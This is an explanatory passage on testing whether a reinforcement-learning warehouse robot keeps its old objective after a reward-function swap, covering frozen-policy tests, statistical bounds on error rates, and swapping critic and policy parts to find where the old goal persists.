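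To test the robot, the engineers replace its reward function, carry out as much of the procedure as they want to assess, and then stop all learning. They also clear the robot's short-term memory between trials and withhold rewards, because some agents take past rewards as an input and can adapt even with fixed parameters.

Testing the robot after the third step, before it gathers any new experience, shows whether the swap redirected it immediately. Testing it again after the fourth step shows what the new experience added.

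The test should cover the whole range of situations the robot may face, including some it rarely met in training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested agents on 32 variations of 17 Atari games and found that they did worse on most of the variations, even though these simplified the games. The engineers should score only situations where the best action differs between the old and new reward functions.

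The engineers also need to compare the retrained robot with one trained from scratch under the new reward function, to tell whether its errors come from the old goal or from poor generalisation. Suppose the retrained robot chooses the old action in 36 of 300 situations. If the robot trained from scratch chooses it in 30, the difference could easily be chance. If it chooses it in only 3, most of the retrained robot's errors probably come from its earlier training. Repeating both kinds of training several times would show whether the difference is typical. The engineers should also test the robot as it was before the swap, to check that the test can detect the old behaviour.

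A reward swap is meant to avoid training from scratch, so the engineers might run the full comparison on a small version of the warehouse, or run it once to check a procedure they expect to use for many later swaps.

Even if the robot never chooses the old action in 300 randomly selected situations, its true error rate could be as high as about 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a robot that makes 1,000 such choices a day might get ten wrong. The result doesn't cover situations outside the range the engineers sampled, where Brown and Young's agents still showed old preferences. It also doesn't show that the robot could cope if somebody moved the rack, because an agent with successor features can pass a test that changes only the reward and still fail when the layout changes.

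A frozen policy can also pass the test while the critic is still stale, because the critic has no effect on the test if the policy alone chooses the actions. When training resumes, the stale critic may push the policy back towards the old behaviour.

### Which part still carries the old objective?

The engineers can find out whether the old objective remains in the critic, the policy or both by exchanging these parts between two agents. They take the old critic and policy from a copy saved before the swap, and the new ones from the robot trained from scratch. They then test all four pairings of critic and policy.

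Suppose the robot samples several turns from its policy at the junction and takes the one with the highest value under its critic. The old policy samples left 95 per cent of the time, and the new policy samples right 95 per cent of the time. The old critic stores 8.1 for left and 0.9 for right, and the new critic stores 0.81 for left and 9 for right. The table gives the probability that the robot turns right, as the new reward function requires.

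| Critic | Policy | 1 suggestion | 4 suggestions | 100 suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| New | Old | 5% | 19% | 99% |
| Old | New | 95% | 81% | 1% |
| New | New | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

With the new critic and the old policy, for example, the robot turns right unless the policy suggests left every time. With four suggestions, the probability of turning right is therefore 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19 per cent.

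If the policy generates only one candidate action, the critic has no effect and replacing the policy is enough. With four candidates, replacing the policy still helps much more than replacing the critic. With 100, the old policy almost always generates at least one right turn, so the critic determines which way the robot turns. The stored numbers are the same in all three cases, but which part mainly keeps the robot turning left depends on how many candidates it chooses from.

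For an actor-critic agent that acts from its policy alone, the engineers can switch learning back on and watch how each combination of old or new policy and critic develops. In the example with options A and B, the old policy takes 60 trials to reach even odds of choosing either option with the old critic, and 30 with the new one. A new policy that chooses A only 5 per cent of the time continues to choose mostly B with the new critic. With the old critic, its probability of choosing A rises to 12 per cent before returning to 5 per cent at trial 29. These figures assume that the critic learns about A on every trial. If it learned only when the agent chose A, the new policy could drift further towards A.

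The same comparison can diagnose a retrained robot that fails the devaluation test, using its current critic and policy instead of the saved ones. If installing only the new critic corrects the robot's choices, the engineers should return to the second step, and if installing only the new policy corrects them, to the third. Parts can be exchanged only if the two agents' networks are separate and accept the same inputs. Even then, a new critic's values may be wrong for an old policy because they are based on different later moves. If the robot still heads for the rack with both new parts installed, the old objective is probably elsewhere, for example in a learned reward predictor, a stored subgoal or a written note.
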